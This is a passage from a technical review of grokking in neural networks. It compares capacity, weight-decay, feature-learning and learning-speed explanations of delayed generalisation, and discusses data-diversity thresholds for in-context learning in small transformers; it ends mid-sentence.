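The limit that weight decay puts on the size of the weights also behaves differently from a storage limit. Weakening weight decay should loosen this limit and let the network memorise more, but in the ungrokking experiments the strength of weight decay did not affect where the transition came. It did matter in Doshi and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers, where networks lost more of their stored errors under stronger weight decay. No rule could supply those answers, so the network could only store them or get them wrong. When a rule can supply the same answers as memorising,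 all that matters is which solution needs smaller weights. Weight decay therefore acts like a capacity limit when a network has to store exceptions, but much less so when it could use a rule instead.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to keep the two ideas apart. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies every output by a power of c. The largest output stays the largest, so the network's answers do not change. Any set of answers the network can give with large weights, including a memorised list, is therefore also possible with small weights, though small weights limit how confident the answers can be.

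### The size of the starting weights

The main gap in the efficiency theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, as they did in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has a bias of its own, similar to that of weight decay. If so, the two effects would add up, which would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it.

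Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the size of the weights at the start of training. They trained networks while holding the total size of the weights fixed at different values. Above a certain size, the networks could always fit the training data, but they did well on test data only within a limited range of sizes. A network that starts above this range quickly finds a solution nearby that fits the training data and does not generalise. Its weights then have to shrink before it can generalise. If weight decay of strength γ is the only pressure left, shrinking from a starting size w₀ to a suitable size w_c takes a time of

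t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay doubles this delay. For a transformer learning modular addition, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to create grokking and to remove it. Image classifiers do not normally grok on handwritten digits, but they did when trained on only 1,000 images with enlarged starting weights. To remove grokking from the modular addition transformer, the researchers started it with slightly smaller weights and kept their total size constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

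Most of these runs used weight decay. One run without it trained a network to predict a property of molecules, and tripling the network's starting weights delayed the fall in test loss until about 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit pressure was at work.

Lyu and colleagues object that this account does not explain why networks should generalise well only at some weight sizes, since a network can give the same answers with weights of any size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear.

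### Late changes in features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that large starting weights matter because they slow down changes in a network's features, the quantities it computes internally from each input. In "lazy" training, the weights change so little relative to their size that the features stay close to their random starting state. The network then behaves like a linear model that can only recombine those features. In "rich" training, the features adapt to the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, using features that suit the task poorly, and improves those features only later.

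Their simplest example is a target that depends on the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, but a network that adapts its features needs only about D. With 100 inputs, that is very roughly 10,000 examples against 100. Between these amounts, a network can fit the training data early without generalising and still have enough data to generalise later. With too few examples it never generalises, and with very many it generalises from the start.

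To control the delay, they multiplied the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. They also adjusted the learning rate so that the network initially fit the training data in about the same time at every α. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and reducing it eliminated grokking. They found this with handwritten digits and with Nanda and colleagues' transformer, without changing the size of the starting weights.

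These experiments are strong evidence that speed controls the delay, because α changes how fast features develop relative to how fast the network fits its training data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes another such intervention, in which Lee and colleagues (2024) greatly shortened the delay on modular multiplication by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient.

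Kumar and colleagues also give a counterexample to explanations that rely on shrinking weights. They trained a two-layer network on 90% of the sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and it grokked while the total size of its weights grew. This does not by itself contradict the efficiency theory, which compares the weights that two circuits need for equal outputs. With no penalty on the weights, only the remaining training loss could drive grokking. An early solution that fits nearly all the data can therefore leave enough loss for a better one to develop slowly.

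Lyu and colleagues prove that something similar happens when a network starts with large weights and has a small amount of weight decay λ. They describe it as a conflict between two biases. The early bias favours a solution built from the network's starting features, and the late bias favours small weights. If training starts with the weights scaled up by a factor of α (a different α from Kumar and colleagues'), they shrink roughly as αe^(−λt) while keeping almost the same proportions. The network stays in the lazy regime as long as this factor is large. The factor reaches 1 at

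t = (ln α)/λ

which has the same form as Liu and colleagues' formula. Lyu and colleagues prove that the change around this time is sharp when α is very large. Shortly before it, the network still behaves like a model with fixed features, and shortly after it, the network has come close to a solution that satisfies the basic conditions for the smallest weights.

In one example of this change, they gave a model 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table and had it fill in the rest. In the limit the theory describes, the early solution is a lookup table that gives the correct value for every training entry and its mirror image, and zero for every other entry. The model fitted the training entries in about ten steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million, when the late bias led it to the simple pattern behind the table.

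The late solution can be worse than the early one. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues used a linear classifier whose early bias spreads weight over many inputs and whose late bias concentrates it on a few. When only 3 out of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the classifier grokked. They then made the label depend on a combination of all the inputs and trained on 32 examples. Test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%, although the training data never changed, which they call "misgrokking". A preference for small weights therefore helps only if the solution with the smallest weights follows the rule. Varma and colleagues' theory is consistent with this result, because it predicts that the rule needs the smallest weights only when there are enough data.

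Whether a network needs weight decay to generalise late depends on the set-up.

| Source | Network and task | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Transformer, division modulo 97 | Generalised after nearly a million steps |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | Did not grok unless they used another form of regularisation |
| Liu and colleagues | Small network trained to copy another, large starting weights | Did not generalise within 100,000 steps |
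| Liu and colleagues | Network predicting a property of molecules, large starting weights | Test loss fell after about 10,000 steps |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two-layer network, addition modulo 23 | Grokked while its weights grew |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two-layer network, addition modulo 97 | Generalised fully, but gradually |

Weight decay is thus one of several causes of the late change. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, it made the change sharper, but the network eventually generalised without it. Runs in which a network did not generalise are less conclusive than runs in which it did, because the network might have generalised with more training.

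Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They suggest it can occur in any model whose search for a solution balances complexity against error. Leon concludes that no unified explanation exists yet, and suggests that many of the theories may describe the same process at different levels.

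### A delayed drop without memorising

A more recent theory questions whether memorising is necessary at all. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied linear networks with three layers and a penalty on the size of the weights. The data contained two features for the network to learn. For each feature, the loss has the form

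½(s − η)² + a penalty proportional to s^(2/3)

where η is the feature's true strength and s is the strength the network has learned. Near s = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so learning a little of a feature is worse than learning none of it. Learning most of it can still be better than either. The network can therefore get stuck without the feature, behind a barrier of higher loss.

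Random variation between training batches can eventually push the network over the barrier. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time increases in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, and measurements at different learning rates fitted this closely. A network that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 passes, whereas one that Ersoy and Wiesner started in a state with only one feature took about 5,500.

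Ersoy and Wiesner then trained a network on only 25 examples, again starting with one feature. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 passes, then fell sharply. The network was linear and the data noisy, so it could not have memorised the examples individually. They conclude that grokking does not require a memorising solution.

This conclusion depends on what counts as grokking. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly long before they generalised. Here, training error stayed on a plateau until it fell together with test error. The network had not finished fitting its data, so the result is closer to a long pause in learning than to a network replacing memorised answers. The trap was also artificial, and the network escaped it only because of noise. Nanda and colleagues, Varma and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues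 all observed grokking when every update used the whole training set, so noise from differences between batches cannot explain those cases.

The idea of a barrier may be more widely useful than that of noise. A barrier would explain how a network could remain at one solution even when another has a lower total loss, and why the outcome could depend on where training starts. Varma and colleagues found such a dependence. Networks trained from scratch needed about twice as much data to reach 70% test accuracy as networks that had already learned the rule.

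## Grokking across model sizes: a race between two measured times

Larger networks can store more and learn faster, so either difference could explain why networks grok only above a certain size. Song and Ye measured capacity, memorisation time and generalisation time in the same family of networks to separate these explanations. They built on an earlier proposal that grokking and double descent both arise because networks learn different patterns at different speeds.

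### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, treat a network as a collection of patterns. A pattern can be anything from a general rule to a list of stored answers. At training step t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at γᵢ, the best the pattern ever does. It reaches half that height at step bᵢ, and a larger αᵢ makes it steeper. The network gets a training example right if at least one of its n patterns does, so

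training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For new examples, each pattern has a second number, gᵢ, which measures how well it generalises. The formula for test accuracy considers every possible set A of patterns:

test accuracy = Σ P(A) × G(A)

P(A) is the probability that the patterns in A, and no others, classify a training example correctly. G(A) is the average g value of the patterns in A.

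Davies and colleagues' model has three types of pattern. The network first learns a heuristic, which generalises well. Soon afterwards it learns an overfitting pattern, which generalises badly. It learns the third pattern slowly, but that pattern generalises well. The model can produce either double descent or grokking, depending only on how accurate the heuristic and the slow pattern eventually become.

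In modular division, the heuristic is that zero divided by anything is zero. Davies and colleagues found that a transformer learned this early, which briefly raised its test accuracy above chance. Its accuracy on the other unseen equations then fell below chance as it memorised the training equations. They think this happened because dividing a nonzero number by different divisors always gives different answers, so an answer memorised for one equation is wrong for every other equation with the same first number.

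In this model, different learning speeds produce the delay but cannot by themselves explain the switch to the rule. Suppose a network has only a memorising pattern with g = 0 and a rule with g = 1, and eventually learns both perfectly. Both patterns then succeed on every training example, so G(A) is the average of 0 and 1, and test accuracy stays at 50% however long training continues. To reach 100%, Davies and colleagues have to make the rule "preferred", which means that G(A) equals the rule's own g whenever the rule succeeds. They attribute this preference to the biases of training but do not derive it. The switch therefore needs a separate cause, such as the greater efficiency of the generalising circuit.

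One critic objected in an online discussion that the theory repackages an observation as an explanation, like saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground. The theory doesn't explain why some patterns are faster to learn than others. One of the team replied that the aim was to show that grokking and double descent are the same thing, much as a law about falling objects covers both bricks and rocks. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a way to unify the two phenomena. But Davies and colleagues chose the speeds to reproduce the curves, so the theory cannot predict when a network will grok unless someone measures the speeds separately.

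### Grokking as networks grow

If patterns develop with model size as they do with training time, test accuracy should lag behind training accuracy as networks get larger. Davies and colleagues tested this by training two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol. As width increased, training accuracy reached its ceiling first, and test accuracy caught up only in wider networks. Test loss fell, rose steeply around the width at which networks could fit the training data, and then fell again. They call this model-wise grokking.

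The same critic pointed out that larger networks generally learn faster and generalise better in a given number of steps. A wider network stopped at 400,000 steps might be further along in the same process. The team member agreed and saw no conflict with the paper. However, wider networks can also store more, so the experiment does not show whether storage or speed produced the pattern.

### Model size and data size together

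In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of different sizes on addition modulo 113, using different amounts of data. To measure how much each network could memorise, they replaced every answer in the table of sums with a random one and recorded how many the network learned. Wider networks memorised more.

Wider networks also needed less data to generalise. At width 64, about 3,000 training sums were enough for nearly perfect test accuracy, while networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. Combining the two trends gives four regimes.

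| Regime | Amount of training data | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | Width 8, 3,000 sums | It memorises some sums, then partly generalises |
| Ungrokking | Little enough to memorise, but too little for the rule to win | Width 32, 2,600 sums | It only memorises |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the amount needed to generalise | Width 32, 3,000 sums | It memorises, then partly generalises |
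| Grokking | More than that amount, but still little enough to memorise | Width 64, 3,000 sums | It memorises, then generalises |

(Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for the loss of a rule that a network had already learned. Here the network never learns it.)

The progression regime best fits the capacity account, because the network is short of space. The network's weights grew as it began to generalise in progression, whereas they shrank in grokking. Huang and colleagues infer that the remaining training loss drives generalisation in progression, and that a preference for small weights drives it in grokking. But progression did not happen in every run, so a shortage of space made generalisation possible but did not guarantee it.

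They also mixed 3,000 addition sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction sums that had random answers. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise than when they trained on addition alone, although on the capacity account the extra memorising should have made the rule for addition more useful. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network needs plenty of spare capacity before it can devote parameters to the rule. However, the number of random answers had little effect on the size required, which is surprising if spare capacity is what matters. Reserving separate parameters for each task reduced the size required, so the two tasks may have interfered with each other.

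In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report the opposite trend, that larger networks need more data. They trained small transformers to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset, which has about 21,000 training reviews. To produce grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay. A one-layer network then fitted the training reviews quickly, but its test accuracy stayed near 50% until about 350,000 steps, when it jumped to about 87%. When they increased the width from 16 to 256, networks needed a larger share of the training reviews to reach 80% test accuracy. Adding layers had a similar effect.

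The two results do not directly contradict each other. Huang and colleagues started from Varma and colleagues' idea of a dataset size at which memorising and generalising are equally efficient. Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. They also acknowledge that larger language models normally do better with the same data, and that their result may be specific to this training set-up. The enlarged starting weights are a likely reason, since they delay the learning of useful features and could delay it more in larger networks. Neither team measured how long networks of each size take to memorise and to generalise, so a network that seemed to need more data may only have needed longer training.

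### Measuring the two times

Song and Ye measured these times in two-layer transformers learning division modulo a prime number p. Their main experiments used the ten primes from 97 to 139 and many network widths, with ten runs for each combination. Each network trained on half of the p(p − 1) possible equations.

Song and Ye estimated capacity with Morris and colleagues' method and found 0.785 bits for each added parameter, less than a quarter of the rate for language models. They trained with dropout and strong weight decay, which may explain some of the difference.

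Memorisation time is the number of passes through the training data a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with as many bits of labels as the division problem. Generalisation time is the number of passes it needs, when trained on division, to answer 99% of unseen equations correctly.

They measured grokking separately, as the delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy on the division problem. They say grokking begins at the smallest network in which all ten runs have this delay.

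### Room to memorise, but no grokking

For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 training equations. The network's output is one of 115 symbols (113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so a random answer carries log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits. The answers take up about 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to hold them.

The capacity account predicts that networks will begin to grok at about this size. Song and Ye found that the smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test equations. As size increased, the first networks to learn both were still slightly smaller than the size needed to memorise the data, at this prime and several others. These networks must have found something more compact than a list, as the capacity account predicts.

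Larger networks, however, continued to generalise without delay even when they had more than enough capacity for the training answers. At p = 113, a network with about 138,000 parameters, two and a half times the number needed, grokked in all ten runs, but the shortest delay was only two passes. Delays this short are much shorter than those in Power and colleagues' experiments. A network could fit its training equations a pass or two before generalising without building a separate memorising solution.

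### How capacity affects speed

Memorisation time explains why networks with enough room may still not memorise first. It depended mainly on f, the share of a network's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

f = bits in the data / (0.785 × number of parameters)

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) passes

Networks of different sizes, with different amounts of data, fell roughly on this one curve. Generalisation time also fell as networks grew, but more gradually. For a network with P parameters, Song and Ye's formula is

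generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11) passes

The table applies both formulas to p = 113.

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Memorisation time (passes) | Generalisation time (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 46% | About 2,000 | About 220 |
| 250,000 | 22% | About 140 | About 100 |
| 500,000 | 11% | About 41 | About 45 |

From the smallest of these networks to the largest, memorisation time falls almost fiftyfold, while generalisation time falls only about fivefold. All three networks have enough capacity to memorise the training answers. The smallest generalises before it memorises them because doing so would fill nearly half of its capacity, which would take thousands of passes through the training data.

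With these formulas, the two times are equal at about 380,000 parameters. When Song and Ye fitted the memorisation formula only to cases in which the data filled at least 22% of capacity, the two times were equal at about 240,000 parameters. With either fit, memorising becomes faster when the data would fill less than a quarter of the network's capacity.

Capacity thus affects the outcome by changing how fast a network memorises, not by forcing it to generalise when storage runs out. A larger network memorises sooner because the same data take up a smaller share of its capacity. Grokking begins once the network is large enough to memorise the data before it generalises.

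The formula probably underestimates memorisation time in nearly full networks, because Song and Ye left out runs that did not finish within 5,000 passes. They later gave some networks up to 30,000 passes at p = 113. Two runs with about 113,500 parameters took 10,416 and 11,724 passes, whereas the formula predicts about 2,700. Networks with about 98,700 and 91,800 parameters had not memorised the data after 30,000 passes, although the answers would have filled only 56% and 60% of their estimated capacity.

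A defender of the capacity account could reply that these networks had less usable capacity than the estimate suggests. Song and Ye's figure is the most information a network stored from any of several data sets, and fitting 99% of one particular set may be harder. This objection matters less for the larger networks, which memorised random data but needed more passes to do so than to learn division.

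### Why memorising slows down

Song and Ye offer a possible reason for the exponential increase. The examples share the same weights, so an update that helps store one can disturb others. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move. If the blocked directions are random, protecting one example leaves an average fraction 1 − c/P of the update's squared length. After n examples, the fraction left is

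(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If learning speed is proportional to this fraction, memorisation time grows as e^(nc/P). The ratio of examples to parameters also determines how full the network is.

Song and Ye set c to the number of wrong answers that compete with each correct one. This gives an exponent between 11.6 and 15.4, instead of the 11.11 in their main formula. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because they chose this value of c after seeing the data and did not measure how many directions an example blocks.

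The size of the exponent also depends on the training procedure. In a separate analysis, using the whole training set for each update instead of batches of 512 examples reduced the exponent from about 17.6 to 7.2. Networks with the same number of parameters can therefore slow down by very different amounts as they approach capacity.

### How well the crossing predicts grokking

Across the ten primes, the model size at which the two measured times crossed was closely related to the size at which grokking began. Their rank correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow the same order, was 0.988. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than the one where the times crossed.

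The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds because larger primes have more equations, so the number of parameters needed to store the answers also increases with every prime. The better evidence for learning speed is that the crossing improved Song and Ye's predictions even when they accounted for this number. The comparison had only ten data points, one for each prime.

The crossing and the start of grokking are also not independent measurements, because both depend on when test accuracy rises in the same division runs. The crossing further depends on the time needed to fit random data, which stands in for the time needed to fit the real equations. Song and Ye therefore describe the match as an empirical diagnostic rather than an independent forecast.

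The random data are an imperfect substitute. They contain the same number of bits as the division answers, but their inputs are random too, so they may be harder to learn. A network can also use partial knowledge of division to fit its training equations sooner. That could explain why grokking begins before the crossing, though Song and Ye don't explain the gap.

Memorisation time also depends on how training accuracy is measured. It was recorded during each pass, while dropout was switching off some units. Measuring it after the pass, with every unit active, shortened memorisation time by a factor of two to fourteen, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. This would move the crossing towards smaller networks. Generalisation time has a different problem, familiar from grokking, which is that the network probably memorises some examples while learning the rule.

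Song and Ye repeated the comparison with other training settings and tasks. In many cases they could not locate both the crossing and the start of grokking.

| What they varied | Cases with both points located | Rank correlation | Typical start of grokking relative to the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime only (main experiment) | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 32% smaller |
| Share of equations used for training | 14 of 25 | 0.982 | 43% smaller |
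| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.806 | 63% smaller |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.000 | 26% smaller |
| Size of starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.700 | 27% smaller |
| Number of layers | 2 of 25 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 59% smaller |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 0.900 | 60% smaller |

The crossing usually puts cases in roughly the right order, but the gap varies too much for one correction to work everywhere. For addition and multiplication, the crossing did not detectably improve on the capacity estimate, although each test had only six data points. Song and Ye consider the results for starting weights and depth inconclusive.

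Depth is difficult to study because it also affects whether training works. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), four of five networks with two layers grokked, after an average delay of 72,000 steps, but none of the five with four layers did. Three of five eight-layer networks grokked when the researchers added connections and normalisation to stabilise training. These networks were also twice as wide, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

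### A prime beyond which grokking should stop

Song and Ye used the two formulas to predict what would happen with larger primes, taking the version of the memorisation formula fitted to the narrower set of cases, 2.94 × e^(15.5f). A larger prime means more data to memorise, so memorisation time increases, while generalisation time falls slightly. The range of network sizes in which memorising is faster therefore shrinks. The formulas predict that this range disappears at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), beyond which no network should grok consistently, whatever its size.

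The capacity account, by contrast, predicts that any network large enough to store the training answers should be able to memorise them first. For p = 197, those answers contain about 147,000 bits, which about 188,000 parameters could hold. Song and Ye tested 18 sizes, from 110,000 to 10 million parameters, so the largest had more than fifty times the capacity it needed. At every size, at least one of the ten runs failed to grok.

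The exact boundary was wrong, however. Five networks beyond the predicted boundary grokked in all ten runs, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Song and Ye found no such networks at 193, 197 or 199, but an additional network at 197, with about 3.3 million parameters, had delays of one or two passes in eight of its ten runs. The boundary therefore depends on requiring a delay in every run, and delays can still occur beyond it.

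Song and Ye also measured the two times for eleven primes from 149 to 197, with five runs at each model size. The measured times crossed at all six primes from 173 upwards, where the formulas had predicted no crossing. Across the eleven primes, comparing the two times was a useful but imperfect guide, correctly indicating in 77 of 106 cases whether every run would have a delay. This suggests that the formulas failed partly because Song and Ye extended them too far.

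Reducing the training data at p = 197 gave another test, because it should make memorising faster and allow grokking at smaller sizes. With five runs per size, grokking began at about 3.3 million parameters when networks trained on half of the equations, 760,000 with 40%, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. The starting size fell as predicted, but less data also reduces the capacity a network needs, so this test separates the accounts less clearly than the absence of consistent grokking in large networks does.

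*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also reports less grokking with larger primes, with the average delay in a transformer falling from 2,086 steps at p = 53 to 585 at p = 127. Its explanation is different. With larger primes, the networks had smaller weights when they finished memorising, so weight decay needed less time to shrink them. Across 49 runs, the delay predicted from the weights had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured delay. The shorter delay could come from the smaller weights, from slower memorising or from both.

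### What scaling exponents can show

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay. The networks were simpler than transformers, with two hidden layers, and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished without training breaking down, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted one formula to the time they took:

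generalisation time ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes a network generalise about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of generalisation time. Kataria concludes that the point at which networks stop memorising depends mainly on the amount of data and regularisation, not on capacity.

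There is good evidence that data has a strong effect, since the exponent was similar for both tasks and for several definitions of success. The effect of width is less certain. Kataria tested only three widths, with one run for most combinations, and gives the exponent as −0.27 ± 0.10.

Even a precise exponent for width would be little evidence for or against the capacity account, because almost every network in the sweep could have stored all its training answers. The networks had between 100,000 and 960,000 parameters. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the smallest could hold about 78,500 bits, while the largest training set contained about 84,500. The experiment therefore barely tests what happens when storage runs out. The formula also describes only the runs that generalised and does not explain why the others did not.

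More examples can make the rule faster to learn, make memorising slower and increase the resources the memorising solution needs, all at the same time. Each of these effects could make a network generalise sooner, so the large exponent for data does not show why more data help. The exponents also do not rank the causes in any absolute sense, because doubling the width and doubling the data are not equivalent changes. By rank correlation, weight decay was more closely related to generalisation time than the amount of data was.

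The exponents also differ between networks. Kataria's widest networks have almost ten times as many parameters as the narrowest and generalise about 1.5 times faster. In Song and Ye's formula for transformers, the same increase in parameters makes generalisation about twelve times faster. One sweep therefore cannot establish that capacity generally has a weak effect on generalisation time.

Kataria also describes a sharp boundary in weight decay. Almost all networks generalised when weight decay (λ) was at least 1, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria suggests that weaker weight decay suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. The experiment cannot establish this, because every run stopped at 150,000 steps. Power and colleagues' best-known network, which had no weight decay, generalised after several times that many steps.

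## A solvable model of memorising and generalising in a small transformer

Song and Ye measured how long their networks took to memorise and to generalise, then fitted formulas to the results. Nguyen and Reddy chose a task simple enough that they could calculate the generalisation time from the equations of gradient descent. They used this calculation to predict how much data a small transformer needs before it generalises. In their network, that amount depends on learning speed.

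### One question, two ways to answer it

In this task, the network receives a sequence of labelled items and must then supply the label of one more item. That item also appears earlier in the sequence, so the network can find it there and copy its label. This solution, called lookup here, is a simple form of in-context learning and works even for items that never appeared in training. But each item keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can also memorise the labels in its weights and ignore the rest of the sequence, a solution called recall here.

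The task comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), in which Chan, Santoro and colleagues used handwritten characters from many alphabets as the items. They tested lookup with new characters and arbitrary labels, which the network could not have stored, and recall with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 made lookup stronger and recall weaker. This was partly because each character appeared less often in training. But even when each character appeared the same number of times, a network trained on 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise them. Using more varied drawings of each character also favoured lookup, because it hampered recall more than lookup.

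### The data diversity threshold

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) created thousands of classification tasks from MNIST by randomly transforming the images and shuffling the labels. An ordinary classifier, which saw one image at a time, could fit a number of tasks proportional to its size, as one would expect if each parameter stores a fixed amount of information.

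A transformer that saw a series of labelled examples from one task went through three stages as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it memorised them. With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which training task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn tasks that were not in its training set, including some built from pictures of clothing instead of digits.

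Kirsch and colleagues give an explanation close to the capacity account. They say that memorising so many tasks is difficult, so "the model is forced to find solutions that are directly learning". But small transformers did not generalise no matter how many tasks they were given, even though a shortage of storage should have affected them most. Too many tasks could also leave a transformer on a plateau, where it neither memorised nor generalised within 50,000 steps. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues gave part of every batch the same labelling, which the network could easily memorise. Some early memorising can therefore help a network to generalise.

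*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a sharper threshold using linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. The transformer saw up to 16 noisy input-output examples and had to predict the next output. The best method for a fixed set of training tasks is to compare the examples with every stored task and average the tasks, weighting each by how well it fits. The best method for new tasks is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients directly from the examples.

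To find the threshold, the researchers trained on more sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks the same. Below the threshold, the extra training made the transformer's predictions more like those of the memorising method. Above it, the predictions became more like those of ridge regression, although the memorising method would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one.

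A standard transformer with the main network's dimensions has about 1.6 million weights, and one with the smaller network's dimensions has about 0.2 million. The two networks therefore differ by a factor of about eight in both threshold and number of weights, as expected if capacity sets the threshold. But widening the main network did not change its threshold. At the threshold, it had between 6 and 12 weights for every coefficient in its training tasks. At 2 bits per weight, that would allow at least 12 bits per coefficient, which is probably more precision than such noisy examples require. However, some of the weights would be needed for the comparison with the examples, so this estimate does not rule out a shortage of capacity.

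Raventós and colleagues tested one version of the capacity account, in which the transformer still stores every task but only roughly. They gave the memorising method blurred versions of the tasks and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. This counts against imprecise storage, but a lack of space could still have led the network to learn a different method.

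They also trained the smaller network four times as long, and its threshold did not change. If slow memorising were the only obstacle, the extra time should have let it memorise more tasks. The learning-speed account can explain the result only if a network that has learned to generalise then memorises extremely slowly, which happens in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the threshold, whereas Varma and colleagues found that it did not change the point at which networks lost the rule for modular addition. In modular addition, the rule and the memorised list gave the same answers. In this model, knowing the training tasks allows more accurate predictions than ridge regression, so weight decay has to outweigh that advantage of memorising.

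### A threshold without a race

A data diversity threshold can also appear when training time is not a factor. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) analysed the same kind of regression with a much simpler network, which they could solve exactly. They calculated the weights that minimise the training loss plus a small penalty, instead of following gradient descent.

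Their network estimates a task's coefficients by multiplying each example's input by its output and averaging the results. It then corrects this rough estimate with a learned matrix, which has about d² weights for inputs of d numbers. Lu and colleagues measured how much larger the error is on new tasks than on the k training tasks. When the sequences are very long, the training data plentiful and the noise small, the difference is approximately

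1 − k/d when k is below d, and 0 when k is above d

On this scale, always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. For inputs of 100 numbers, the gap is about 0.5 with 50 training tasks, 0.1 with 90 and zero with more than 100.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Fifty lists of coefficients can span at most 50 of the 100 possible directions. The network reduces its error on the training tasks by discarding everything in the other directions as noise. A new task has about half of its signal in those other directions, so the network loses that half. Once the training tasks span every direction, the network has nothing to discard.

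The threshold comes from what this architecture can compute rather than how much it can store, although the tasks at that point contain d × d coefficients, about as many as the network has weights. The matrix encodes only which directions the tasks occupy, not the individual tasks, and beyond the threshold it cannot distinguish a training task from a new one.

Full transformers can memorise far more. For inputs of eight numbers, Lu and colleagues' formula would put the threshold at about eight tasks, but the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' main network was more than 16,000. Part of the difference comes from how the two papers define the threshold, because that network began to outperform the memorising method on new tasks when trained on only about 64 tasks. Lu and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear transformer with two blocks, and its gap approached zero with somewhat fewer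 tasks than input dimensions. Their theory shows that something other than learning speed can cause a threshold, but it does not identify the cause in larger networks.

### Two circuits that share one loss

Nguyen and Reddy simplified Chan and colleagues' task. Before training, they generated K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence contained N = 100 labelled items drawn from this set, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. Their transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. It learned recall but not lookup when K was far below about 10,000, and the reverse when K was far above that.

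To analyse this, they built a simpler model with two separate circuits. The memorising circuit is an MLP that sees only the last item. The lookup circuit is an attention layer with just two adjustable numbers, β and w. Each circuit produces a score, and the model adds them:

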